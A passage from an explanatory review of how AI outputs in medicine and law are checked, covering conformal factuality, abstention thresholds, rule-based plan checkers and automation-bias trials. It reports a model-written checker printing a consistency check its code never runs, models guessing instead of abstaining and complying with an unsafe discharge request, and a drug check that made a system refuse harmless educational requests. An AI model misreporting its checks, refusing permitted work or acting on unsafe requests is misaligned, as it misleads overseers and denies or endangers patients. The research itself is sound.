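Consistent errors are common enough to matter. In the test by Wang and colleagues, all eight samples agreed on 746 MedQA questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

The researchers tried to detect these errors by retrieving documents that argued against each unanimous answer and asking the model again. On three sets of questions, the majority answer changed for 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and 3% to 6% of the right ones. A change is therefore a useful warning, but this check missed most of the wrong answers. Comparing the reasons behind the eight answers also helped detect errors, and combining both checks with token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.730 for the unanimous answers.

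Sampling from several models should help when they make different mistakes. *AcuityBench* (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro how urgently a patient needed care, and pooled up to 15 answers per case. The pooled answers matched the spread of expert opinion more closely than any single model's answers did, but they were still far more certain than the experts.

### Conformal factuality

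Deleting doubtful claims is an alternative to withholding a whole answer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to choose the cut-off so that the remaining text is entirely correct at a chosen rate:

1. Split each answer into claims and give every claim a confidence score. One of their scoring methods generates five more answers and finds the share that contain the claim.
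2. Label the claims as true or false in a set of past cases, called calibration cases.
3. For each calibration case, record the highest score of any false claim, or the lowest possible score if there are none.
4. Arrange these numbers from lowest to highest and choose one as the threshold.
5. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores at or below the threshold.

With *n* calibration cases and an error limit of α, the threshold is the number in this position:

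⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

For 99 cases and a 10% limit, this is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th number. The new case brings the total to 100. If it resembles the others, its highest false score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions, so that score has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th calibration number. When it is no higher, the threshold removes every false claim in the new case.

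The method deletes claims from an answer so that the remaining ones are all correct with a probability of at least 90%. An empty answer counts as correct. This guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, although the method deletes more true claims when they are. In short biographies written by GPT-4, it raised the share of fully correct answers from about 25% to 80% while keeping around half of the claims.

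The method's main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the new case is statistically interchangeable with the calibration cases. A hospital that calibrates on last year's patients and then opens a cancer unit no longer meets this assumption. The 90% figure is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With only about 25 cases in each set, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across random splits.

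### What an average leaves out

Suppose a system with a 10% limit on its error rate advises 1,000 patients, 900 with common conditions and 100 with rare ones. It gives a wrong answer to 5% of those with common conditions (45 patients) and 55% of those with rare ones (55 patients). The overall error rate is 10%, so the system meets its limit, but a patient with a rare condition is more likely than not to get a wrong answer.

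*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) found that models stated far too much confidence in their answers on rare diseases. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which abstention harmed patients with under-represented conditions even though the average calibration error looked small.

Calibrating each group separately would help, but it needs enough cases in every group. With a 10% limit and eight cases, the formula sets the threshold at the ninth-lowest number, but there are only eight. With nine cases, the threshold is the highest of the nine numbers, and applying it may delete most of the answer. Even with enough cases, each group's guarantee holds only on average across the patients in that group.

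The guarantee also doesn't cover what the system deletes. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and a model recommends an ACE inhibitor in all five of its extra answers, but only two include the warning about angioedema. The system keeps the recommendation, which scores 1.0, and deletes the warning, which scores 0.4. Every remaining claim is true, so the answer counts as a success, but it could lead a doctor to give the man with the old discharge letter a drug that is dangerous for him. A safer system would keep low-scoring warnings and flag them for the doctor to check.

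### When acting is better than deferring

The right threshold depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right, *B* the benefit of acting on a right answer and *H* the harm of acting on a wrong one, both compared with deferring to a person. Acting is better on average when

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* > 0, which means *p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

Suppose a right answer saves a lawyer ten minutes and a wrong one takes 190 minutes to fix. The confidence threshold for acting on an answer is then 190/200, or 95%. This threshold works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. If its confidence is 95% but it is right only 85% of the time, acting on its answers loses an average of 20 minutes per case (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 190).

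A wrong prescription might do 999 times as much harm as a correct one does good, which gives a threshold of 99.9% for acting without a doctor. Among the medical answers to which Jev gave a probability of at least 0.90, 98.3% were correct, with a confidence interval of 97.2% to 99.0%. Even the top of that interval is below the threshold, so every prescription would go to a doctor.

The formula may also explain why models guess. A test that counts only right answers has no penalty for wrong ones, so *H* is 0, the threshold is 0, and the best strategy is always to answer.

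Demir tested a way to reduce guessing on the multiple-choice questions about what a cited case held, some of which had no right option. The system accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a cheap decision model chose the same one. This cut wrong citations from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, but raised unnecessary reviews (cases sent to a person although the right holding was available) from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second model prevents 9.0 wrong citations for every 9.7 unnecessary reviews it adds, so it is worth using if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review. Few lawyers would put the ratio that low. If the ratio is ten, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the questions to a person. Demir knows of no study that has measured the real ratio.

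When a model defers to a person, the result also depends on how well that person decides. *OmniMed-Jev* cites a 2025 study in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians working without a model.

### How often models decline to answer

Models often answer when they should abstain. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from half of the questions in two medical exam sets and told five models that they could abstain. The models still chose an option for 53% to 82% of the altered questions. A prompt that encouraged caution lowered the average rate from about 70% to 48%. With that prompt, accuracy on the unaltered questions fell by only about one percentage point for four of the models, but by more for Grok 3.

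The researchers also asked 861 open-ended health questions and had models grade the answers. The models answered too soon in 73% to 96% of cases when a question lacked necessary details but contained no sign of danger, and in 5% to 36% when it lacked such details but contained signs of an emergency. One request in a separate adversarial set described a five-year-old with signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Four of the five models complied, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

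Models rarely abstained in other tests either. In *CLEAR* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that models rarely abstained even when the researchers hid the question itself. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) reports that an explicit option to abstain helped more than a larger model or a more elaborate prompt.

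Most of these models now have successors, but the newer ones in Demir's October 2026 test had the same weakness. When the right holding was missing, Claude Haiku 5.5 chose a wrong one 81% of the time. Jev did so 30% of the time, the lowest rate of any model, but it also abstained on 26% of questions that had a right answer. Haiku and Gemini 3.8 Flash are relatively cheap models, so the most capable ones may do better.

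When a system is uncertain, sometimes the best response is to ask for more information. If the record doesn't show whether a patient has had angioedema, the system could ask before it recommends a drug or calls a doctor. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models 50 synthetic patients, each at four stages of completeness, and let them diagnose, ask for one more fact or defer. The models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 cases. Even when given all the available evidence, Qwen asked for more in half of those cases, Gemini in 6% and GPT in 2%. The questions Qwen chose didn't reliably improve its diagnoses more than random questions did.

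## Checking plans and recommendations against rules

An explicit rule shows which fact to ask for, such as whether a patient has had angioedema. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) describes a prescription-checking system that reports missing patient data instead of guessing a verdict.

Rules cover only part of a plan, however. The table separates what a program can check from what a person has to decide.

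| Part of the plan | What a program can check | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Whether it is within the limit for the patient's weight and kidney function | Whether fewer side effects are worth a weaker effect |
| Choice of drug | Whether it conflicts with a recorded allergy or another drug | Whether the benefit justifies a known risk |
| Order of steps | Whether the biopsy comes before the chemotherapy | Whether the patient can safely wait for the result |
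| Filing deadline | Whether the planned date is within the time limit | Whether to file early or negotiate first |
| Legal test | Whether the brief addresses every element and cites evidence for each | Which argument to put first, and whether to settle |

The last column depends partly on what the patient or client wants. Some rules also require judgment to apply. In Ms Ortega's case, a program can count the sixteen days but can't determine whether that is a "reasonable time" for a repair. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026) separately lists guideline conditions that don't translate faithfully into logic, instead of replacing them with broader ones. A reviewer can then check the listed conditions by hand.

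For the rules that do translate, a program has advantages over a model judge. *Closing the Loop* (2026) gives three reasons to trust a small rule checker for law: people can inspect its code, the language model can't influence it, and its solver uses mathematically sound methods. A solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together.

*Know Your Limits* (2026) compared solvers with language models on legal reasoning. The most accurate method was a language model that reasoned over formal statements itself, but models sometimes added unstated assumptions, while the solver used only the statements and rules it was given. In Ms Ortega's case, a model might assume that a telephone call counts as notice, but a solver would need someone to enter that as a rule first. This extra step can be inconvenient, but it exposes the assumption that would lose her case.

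### Propose, check and revise

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed a loop that combines a language model with separate checkers, which they call critics:

1. The model proposes a plan.
2. The system translates the plan into the form that each critic needs.
3. Hard critics test whether the plan is correct, including the order of its steps and its use of time and resources. Soft critics, which may be language models, assess its style and how well it fits the user's preferences.
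4. If a critic objects, the system combines the objections and returns them to the model.
5. The model revises the plan, and the loop continues until every hard critic accepts it or the system reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

Suppose the model first proposes an ACE inhibitor and an ARB together. The checker returns the plan with a note that the guideline excludes this combination. The model then replaces the ARB with a calcium channel blocker, and the checker rejects the ACE inhibitor because the patient's record mentions angioedema. A third plan might avoid both problems. Giving specific reasons helps because a rejection alone would not indicate which drug to change.

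In early tests, the loop produced correct plans for 82% of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds, while GPT-4 alone solved about a third. The loop reached 70% on delivery problems, but only about 10% on block-stacking problems in which the names of the actions and objects were disguised. The model rarely proposed a plausible plan for these, so the checker rarely had a good plan to accept.

Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that language models can't plan on their own, which is no longer true. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new planning tasks for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, the best conventional planning program solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. The researchers still ran every plan through a separate validator, because a model may produce an invalid plan at any time.

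The loop also makes a weak checker more dangerous, because each retry is another chance for a bad plan to pass. If a model judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad plans and the model proposes 15 bad ones, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 79% (1 − 0.9¹⁵), assuming its errors are independent. This is a good reason to use fixed rules to check the requirements a plan must meet, and to leave only style and preference to a model.

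### Combining logic with checks of meaning

Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, use one check for the facts in a written report that fit into fields and another for the prose. Their system, HAIMEDA, helps an expert witness in Germany write reports on damaged medical devices. The language model runs on the expert's own hardware because his duty of confidentiality prevents him from sending case files elsewhere.

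The first check takes place before the model writes anything. Logical rules determine whether the input contains enough information for the section. For example, a description of the damage needs one of two sets of facts:

- the type of device, its serial number and its category; or
- its category, a description of the damage and the party involved.

If neither set is complete, the system doesn't call the model. Another rule asks for more information when the input contains a safety-critical term.

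After the model writes the section, the system compares it with the input. Pattern matching handles dates, numbers and identifiers. It accepts "03.11.2024" for "2024-11-03" but flags "BF-1HTJO" when the input has "BF-1HTJ0", which ends in a zero. For free text, the system calculates how similar each statement is to the source material, using five measures that cover both wording and meaning. It also runs the comparison in reverse to find facts the report left out.

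The researchers tested each component 100 times with correct statements, planted errors and deliberate omissions. The table shows the percentage of errors each detected.

| What the system checked | Method | Invented content | Missing content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required input | Logic | Not tested | 100 |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | Pattern matching | 83 | 90 |
| Phrases | Rules about meaning | 76 | 90 |
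| Whole statements | Similarity | 72 | 65 |

Detection falls as the content becomes less structured. The 100% rate means only that the software detected every empty field, and a wrong serial number would still pass this check. All the figures measure recall, so they don't show how often the system flagged correct text.

The expert wrote three reports with the system and three without it. With the system, his total time fell by 30%. He spent half as much time on writing and a third less on research, but twice as long on the final review. Six reports by one person are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result suggests that automatic checks don't remove the work of reviewing, and that any fair calculation of the time saved has to include review time.

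A check can also do harm if it is applied to the wrong tasks. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system that compares drugs with the patient's condition before it writes a document such as a leaflet. When the developers applied this check to every kind of task, the system's score in a 50-case test fell by 13.8 percentage points. It had begun to refuse harmless requests, including educational ones, because they mentioned a drug by name.

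### A correct calculation from a wrong number

Doctors often adjust a dose to creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys remove waste. The Cockcroft-Gault formula estimates it in millilitres per minute from the patient's age in years, weight in kilograms and blood creatinine in mg/dL:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

The result is 15% lower for women. For example, the model might propose enoxaparin, an injected drug that slows clotting, for an 80-year-old man who weighs 60 kg and has a clot in a deep vein. The drug's US label gives a treatment dose of 1 mg per kilogram every 12 hours, or once a day if the clearance is below 30.

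His latest creatinine is 1.8, but the software extracts an older result of 1.5 from his chart.

| | Value the software used | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 1.5 mg/dL | 1.8 mg/dL |
| Calculation | 60 × 60 / (72 × 1.5) | 60 × 60 / (72 × 1.8) |
| Clearance | 33 mL/min | 28 mL/min |
| Dose under the label | 60 mg every 12 hours | 60 mg once a day |
| Total per day | 120 mg | 60 mg |

The checker approves 120 mg a day, twice what the label recommends for this man, and he could bleed dangerously. The formula, arithmetic and rule are correct. Rerunning the check would give the same answer, and so would a second checker that used the same extracted value.

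A mistake in the encoded rule can cause the same overdose. If the patient were a woman with a creatinine of 1.5, her clearance would be 28 (33.3 × 0.85). A program that omitted the adjustment for women would calculate 33 and approve the higher dose, even though its data about her were correct.

Checks on legal deadlines can fail in the same way. In most US federal civil cases, a party has 30 days from the entry of judgment to file a notice of appeal. If the court enters judgment on 2 March, the deadline is 1 April. Suppose the lawyer receives a copy on 9 March and the software counts from that day. It calculates a deadline of 8 April and approves a plan to file on 7 April. The arithmetic is correct, but the filing is six days late and the client may lose the right to appeal.

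A formal check is reliable only if its encoded rules and the facts it receives are correct, and both are often wrong when a language model supplies them. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026), an expert audited 565 rules that models had translated from guidelines. In 14 cases, or 12.6% of the errors, the model had invented a condition, omitted an important exclusion or reversed a comparison such as "less than". These figures imply about 111 errors, or roughly one for every five rules. Other errors made rules too broad. For example, a recommendation from a section on type 2 diabetes could lose the condition that the patient has diabetes, because only the section heading mentioned it.

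In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the facts separately. In their system, a small language model extracts facts from the record into fixed fields, a program follows the guideline's decision rules, and the model writes the plan. They first gave the program and the model the same facts about patients with lung cancer, including the correct stage of the disease. The program selected the same part of the guideline as the patient's clinicians in 79.9% of cases, and the model with its best prompt did so in 59.5%. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't help (58.3%).

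The researchers then kept the rules the same and made the inputs worse. The program agreed with the clinicians in 67.0% of cases when it received structured facts and a separate step worked out the stage, but in 24.7% when it received a free-text summary and the model's own guess at the stage. The tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones would probably extract the facts more accurately. Even so, the results suggest that a hospital with reliable rules would gain most from improving the inputs.

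Some of these errors are easy to guard against. The checker can show each value with its date and source, so the doctor sees that the creatinine of 1.5 is an old result. It can also repeat the calculation with every recent value and flag the dose if the results fall on both sides of 30. For deadlines, it can show the event that started the count and link to the court's record of it.

### Evidence that accompanies the answer

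Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, generalise this idea in a framework called TAIR (Trustworthy AI Results). For each question, the system has to produce an answer and an evidence structure that a person or program can check without trusting the model. Checking the evidence should be much easier than producing it. If the check finds a gap, the system revises the answer or its evidence and tries again.

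Their first example comes from mathematics, where a Pratt certificate proves that a number *N* is prime. It lists the prime factors of *N* − 1 and a number *a* that meets two conditions:

- *a* to the power *N* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *N*.
- For every prime factor *p* of *N* − 1, *a* to the power (*N* − 1)/*p* leaves a different remainder.

For *N* = 7, the prime factors of 6 are 2 and 3, and *a* = 3 works. Dividing 3⁶ = 729 by 7 leaves a remainder of 1, while 3³ leaves 6 and 3² leaves 2. Anyone can check this without knowing how the model found it. In the paper, Claude produced a certificate of this kind for 474,397,531, along with a formal proof for a proof-checking program.

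Law has no equivalent of this proof, so the second example uses a map of arguments. The question was whether a woman could sue a hotel over its website when she never intended to stay there. Claude extracted 40 arguments, with 52 attacks and 40 relations of support between them, from 164 pages of Supreme Court briefs. A lawyer can look up each argument in its brief and see which objections remain unanswered. The map can show that a position is defensible, but not that it is right.

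Claude also wrote a program to check the map. The program confirms that all 92 relations connect arguments that exist. It then prints that the order of the briefs is consistent, but the code never tests this. Bowers and Ludäscher invite readers to examine the code and decide whether to trust it. The example shows why the checker should come from somewhere other than the model, or at least be tested on known errors. TAIR is a proposal that its developers haven't yet evaluated.

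### Scoring a plan with no single right answer

Rules can eliminate a dangerous plan, but several others may remain. Researchers can compare these by scoring them against an expert panel's rubric, as in the trial of GPT-4 and management decisions. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* to test their own system, MedGPT Clinical Explorer. The system sets out alternative treatments, the conditions for each and what to do if those conditions change.

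Twenty senior physicians from 15 institutions wrote six requirements for each of 40 cases, without seeing any of the plans. Of the 240 requirements, 139 describe something acceptable and 101 something acceptable only under certain conditions. Each requirement gets a score *r* of 0, 1 or 2 and has a weight *w* of 3, or 2 if it concerns reassessment. The score for a plan is

100 × Σ *wr* / (2 × Σ *w*).

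Each of 250 physicians from 98 institutions wrote plans for nine cases, working on three alone, three with reference material and three with the system. Language models scored the 2,250 plans.

| | Alone | With reference material | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 53.4 | 61.1 | 66.3 |
| Plans that passed every required check | 44.1% | 61.3% | 70.2% |

The second row matters because an average can hide a serious omission. Suppose five requirements have a weight of 3 and one has a weight of 2, for a maximum of 34 points. A plan that ignores one safety requirement but meets all the others gets 28 points, or a score of 82. The researchers therefore added a separate test of nine items, and a plan that fails any one item fails the test. About three in ten plans still failed it when physicians had the system.

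Reference material accounted for more than half of the improvement in the average score, so comparing only with unaided physicians would have exaggerated what the system adds. The system's own plans, in the same format, scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians who used it. The study didn't record which suggestions the physicians read or rejected, so the gap could reflect good judgment, lack of time or a scoring method that favours the system's style. All 40 cases had also been used to develop or evaluate the system.

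The score may also fail to detect omissions. When the researchers deleted relevant content from 36 plans, the score fell for 20 but rose for 15, and the average change was only −0.66 points. The score agreed reasonably well with two surgeons' overall opinions (a correlation of 0.67). It may therefore be useful for comparing large groups of plans, but a hospital shouldn't use it to approve an individual one. It also doesn't measure whether patients do better.

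*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) uses general criteria instead of requirements for each case. Its benchmark contains 300 published cases, most of them difficult. A language model plays up to five specialists, who write separate opinions and then review a joint report for up to five rounds. Each report gets 0 to 3 points on each of eight criteria, including factual accuracy, reasoning, management and safety. To keep good writing from offsetting a fabricated test result, a report with an invented fact that matters clinically gets 0 for accuracy, and any part of the plan that depends on that fact can get at most 1.

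Six physicians rated reports on 110 of the cases, and the researchers used their ratings to adjust a model judge, which then graded 3,040 reports on the other 190 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with an average of 2.77 for its structured reports. But the judge's accuracy varied by criterion. On validation cases, it differed from the physicians' scores by an average of 0.50 points for management, 1.07 for safety and 1.67 for the final conclusion. Giving every conclusion a 1.5 would never be off by more than 1.5 points, so the judge did worse on conclusions than a constant guess. Its management grades are therefore more credible than its conclusion grades, which a single average doesn't show.

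### When experts disagree

Agreement between simulated specialists is weak evidence of quality. In AI Consilium, 97.8% of the joint reports eventually received unanimous approval. Reports that needed one round of review averaged a score of 2.53, compared with 2.42 for those that needed two and 2.44 for those that needed more. Since one model played every specialist, they could all make the same mistake.

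Human experts disagree more often, even about whether a plan meets a written requirement. In the lung cancer study, two physicians who scored the system's reports against the 240 requirements agreed on 78% of them. In another test, the researchers changed the conditions of a case and asked whether the plan was still coherent. The physicians agreed with each other on 67% of the individual requirements, and each agreed with the AI judges' consensus on only 40%. A model judge can't settle a dispute between experts if it agrees with either of them less often than they agree with each other.

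Averaging the experts' scores discards useful information. Scores of 3, 3 and 0 have the same average as three scores of 2, but the 0 may come from the only expert who noticed a contraindication. An evaluator should ask why the scores differ before averaging them. If the experts disagree about a fact, such as whether the patient has had angioedema, someone can look it up. If they disagree about the wording of a requirement, the panel can rewrite it. Wang and colleagues also recorded reasonable disagreements in their reference, so that a plan doesn't have to match one expert's preference to score well.

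Other disagreements remain even when everyone accepts the same facts. One patient in the lung cancer study was 68, needed continuous oxygen and had a suspected recurrence of cancer after surgery. Radiotherapy might control the tumour but could permanently damage the patient's lungs. Two experts could agree on both points and still recommend different treatments because they weigh the risks differently. The doctor then has to explain the options and find out which risk the patient would rather take.

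## How well professionals catch errors when they review outputs

A doctor who discusses options with a patient has often read the model's recommendation first. Ashoo points out that much of clinical AI safety depends on the doctor noticing when the output is wrong. Researchers can test this by giving doctors advice known to be wrong and counting how often they follow it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, or accepting automated recommendations too readily, can lead people to act on bad advice or miss a problem because the software raised no alarm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. The bias was later found in medicine, well before language models. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms that a program had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the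 wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists scored 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested score. The radiologists believed these scores came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

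| Radiologists' experience | Correct scores with a right suggestion | Correct scores with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got most of these mammograms wrong. Real products may be wrong less often, so the figures don't predict error rates in a clinic. Reviewing a treatment plan may also be harder than reading a mammogram, which is a recognition task.

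### Two reliance rates

A reviewer can fail by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting right advice. Two rates measure these separately:

- **Adoption rate:** when the reviewer's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, how often the reviewer switched to the advice.
- **Resistance rate:** when the reviewer's first answer was right and the advice was wrong, how often the reviewer kept that answer.

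Researchers call the rate at which reviewers adopt correct advice from a model "relative AI reliance", and the rate at which they resist incorrect advice "relative self-reliance". An ideal reviewer would score 100% on both. Someone who always copies the model scores 100% for adoption and 0% for resistance, and someone who never changes an answer scores the reverse.

### The CORA study

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both rates with CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and each answered 16 multiple-choice questions in three steps:

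1. The physician chose an answer without help.
2. The physician saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, and marked each passage as supporting that answer or not.
3. The physician kept the first answer or changed it.

The 46 physicians made 736 decisions. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 physicians improving and one getting worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The published counts are detailed enough to work out where the remaining errors came from.

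| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 |

The adoption rate was 110 out of 171 (64.3%) and the resistance rate was 31 out of 48 (64.6%), so the physicians were not simply copying CORA. If they had copied it every time, they would have answered 644 questions correctly (87.5%), more than they did using their own judgment. Nearly half of their remaining errors, 61 of 128, came from rejecting a correct answer from CORA.

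The table also shows that the final decision was right in only 31 of the 92 cases where CORA gave a wrong answer. In all 31, the physician already had the right answer and kept it. When the physician and CORA both started with a wrong answer, reading the evidence never led the physician to the right one.

### When a citation seems to support the advice

The physicians' reliance on CORA depended strongly on whether they thought a citation supported its answer.

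| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to CORA's right one | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed supportive, physicians gave up their own answer 77% of the time if CORA was right and 65% of the time if it was wrong. Accepting the citation therefore did little to help them tell good advice from bad. When no citation seemed supportive, they were much more careful, but missed two-thirds of the chances to correct their own mistakes.

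Trusting a cited answer was still a reasonable policy. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians who rated them saw a supporting citation, and on 65.8% of the others. Among the 144 decisions in the left-hand column of the table where only the physician or only CORA was right, CORA was right 121 times, so a physician would usually have gained by following it. But the policy fails when a cited answer is wrong, and a last check is meant to catch those errors.

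Chanda and colleagues suggest that the citations misled physicians because they were on the right subject, such as the right disease or drug, but lacked the evidence needed to settle the question. A physician may see several matching details and not notice that the decisive one is missing. Automated checkers have the most difficulty with similar cases, in which a source supports only part of a claim.

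The study doesn't show that the citations caused the physicians to change their answers, because the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician already convinced by the answer may have been more willing to call a passage supportive. Some questions may also have had an especially plausible wrong answer, which would make both convincing citations and changes of mind more likely.

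The resistance rates are also based on small samples. The 95% confidence interval is 17% to 53% for 8 of 23, and 79% to 100% for 23 of 25. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. To find the cause, researchers would have to present both right and wrong answers with citations that support them, citations that only match the topic, citations that contradict them, and no citations.

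Every physician answered alone first and with CORA second, so some of the rise in accuracy may have come from thinking about the question again. No group had a guideline and a search tool without CORA.

### Trials with deliberate errors

Randomised trials give stronger evidence that wrong advice does harm. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a team in Pakistan recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

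Physicians who received the altered advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians who received the altered advice also named the correct diagnosis as their first choice less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups used it.

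The score averages all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the advice in the other three had no effect on the difference, scores on the flawed cases were about 28 points lower. Some of that gap may not be automation bias, because the comparison group received correct advice for the same cases. The difference therefore combines the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help, and a third group without AI advice would have separated the two. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not make the errors harmless.

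Ashoo describes a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026 that tested detection more directly. Junior clinicians looked for hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o during simulated encounters. They found 15.8% of the hallucinations, about one in six, and 13% of the clinicians found none, though senior doctors might do better. Detection did not improve when the stakes were higher, which is a problem for any policy that relies on people to read more carefully when an error would be serious.

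A model's explanation can mislead people even when the model provides nothing else. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students early in their training to correct explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. Students who read misleading explanations were also not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so they would miss many errors if they sought a second opinion only when they felt unsure.

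### Experience and prior opinions

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) describes a recent, more encouraging experiment on skin disease, in which primary care physicians generally resisted wrong AI advice. The physicians had to list possible diagnoses, a harder task than that given to people without medical training, who judged whether moles were cancerous. The physicians did best when they saw only the model's prediction, and explanations written by a language model helped them least.

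In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians' accuracy held steady when the language model was wrong, and their resilience increased with clinical experience. For laypeople, the model's explanations improved accuracy by about 13% when the model was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, the explanations help laypeople on average only when the model is right more than about 62% of the time (21/34).

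Orson Xu, the study's lead author, suggests that clinicians compare the AI's explanation with a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas laypeople use the explanation to form an opinion. This fits part of the CORA results, since those physicians also had a first answer and resisted 92% of the wrong advice when no citation seemed to support it. But they followed most of the wrong advice that did seem to have support. More than three-quarters of the physicians who had finished their specialist training had at least four years of experience since then. Experience probably gives some protection against an explanation that merely sounds good, but less when the explanation comes with a plausible source.

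### Warning the reviewer

General advice to be careful doesn't seem to help much. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a quasi-experimental study, tested an exercise meant to match physicians' trust in the AI to its real accuracy. The exercise didn't warn physicians when they were trusting the AI too much. Those who did it were no more accurate than those who didn't, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%.

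Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested more specific warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without two cues. The first cue set expectations by showing the model's accuracy on a benchmark. The second showed an accuracy rating for the case at hand, as a number and a coloured traffic light. The researchers produced this rating by averaging ratings from three language models of different families. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

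The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the cues probably helped, but the benefit could be small. Everyone in the treatment group saw both cues, so the trial can't show which one was responsible. The traffic light is the more likely explanation, because a benchmark score is the same for every case and doesn't help a physician decide which recommendation to doubt.

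A traffic light can itself cause automation bias. If the three rating models share a mistake, a wrong recommendation gets a green light, and the physician has one more reason to accept it. Warnings were also unusually useful in the trial because its error rate was one in two. In a clinic where errors are rare, most warnings would be false alarms. Before using such cues, a hospital should measure how often a green light accompanies a wrong answer.

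Chanda and colleagues suggest other changes to the display. The software could warn that its search found little evidence, distinguish a source that proves the answer from one merely on the same topic, and require the physician to make an explicit check before changing an answer. These suggestions follow from the pattern of errors in their study, but the researchers haven't tested them.

### Who gives the first opinion

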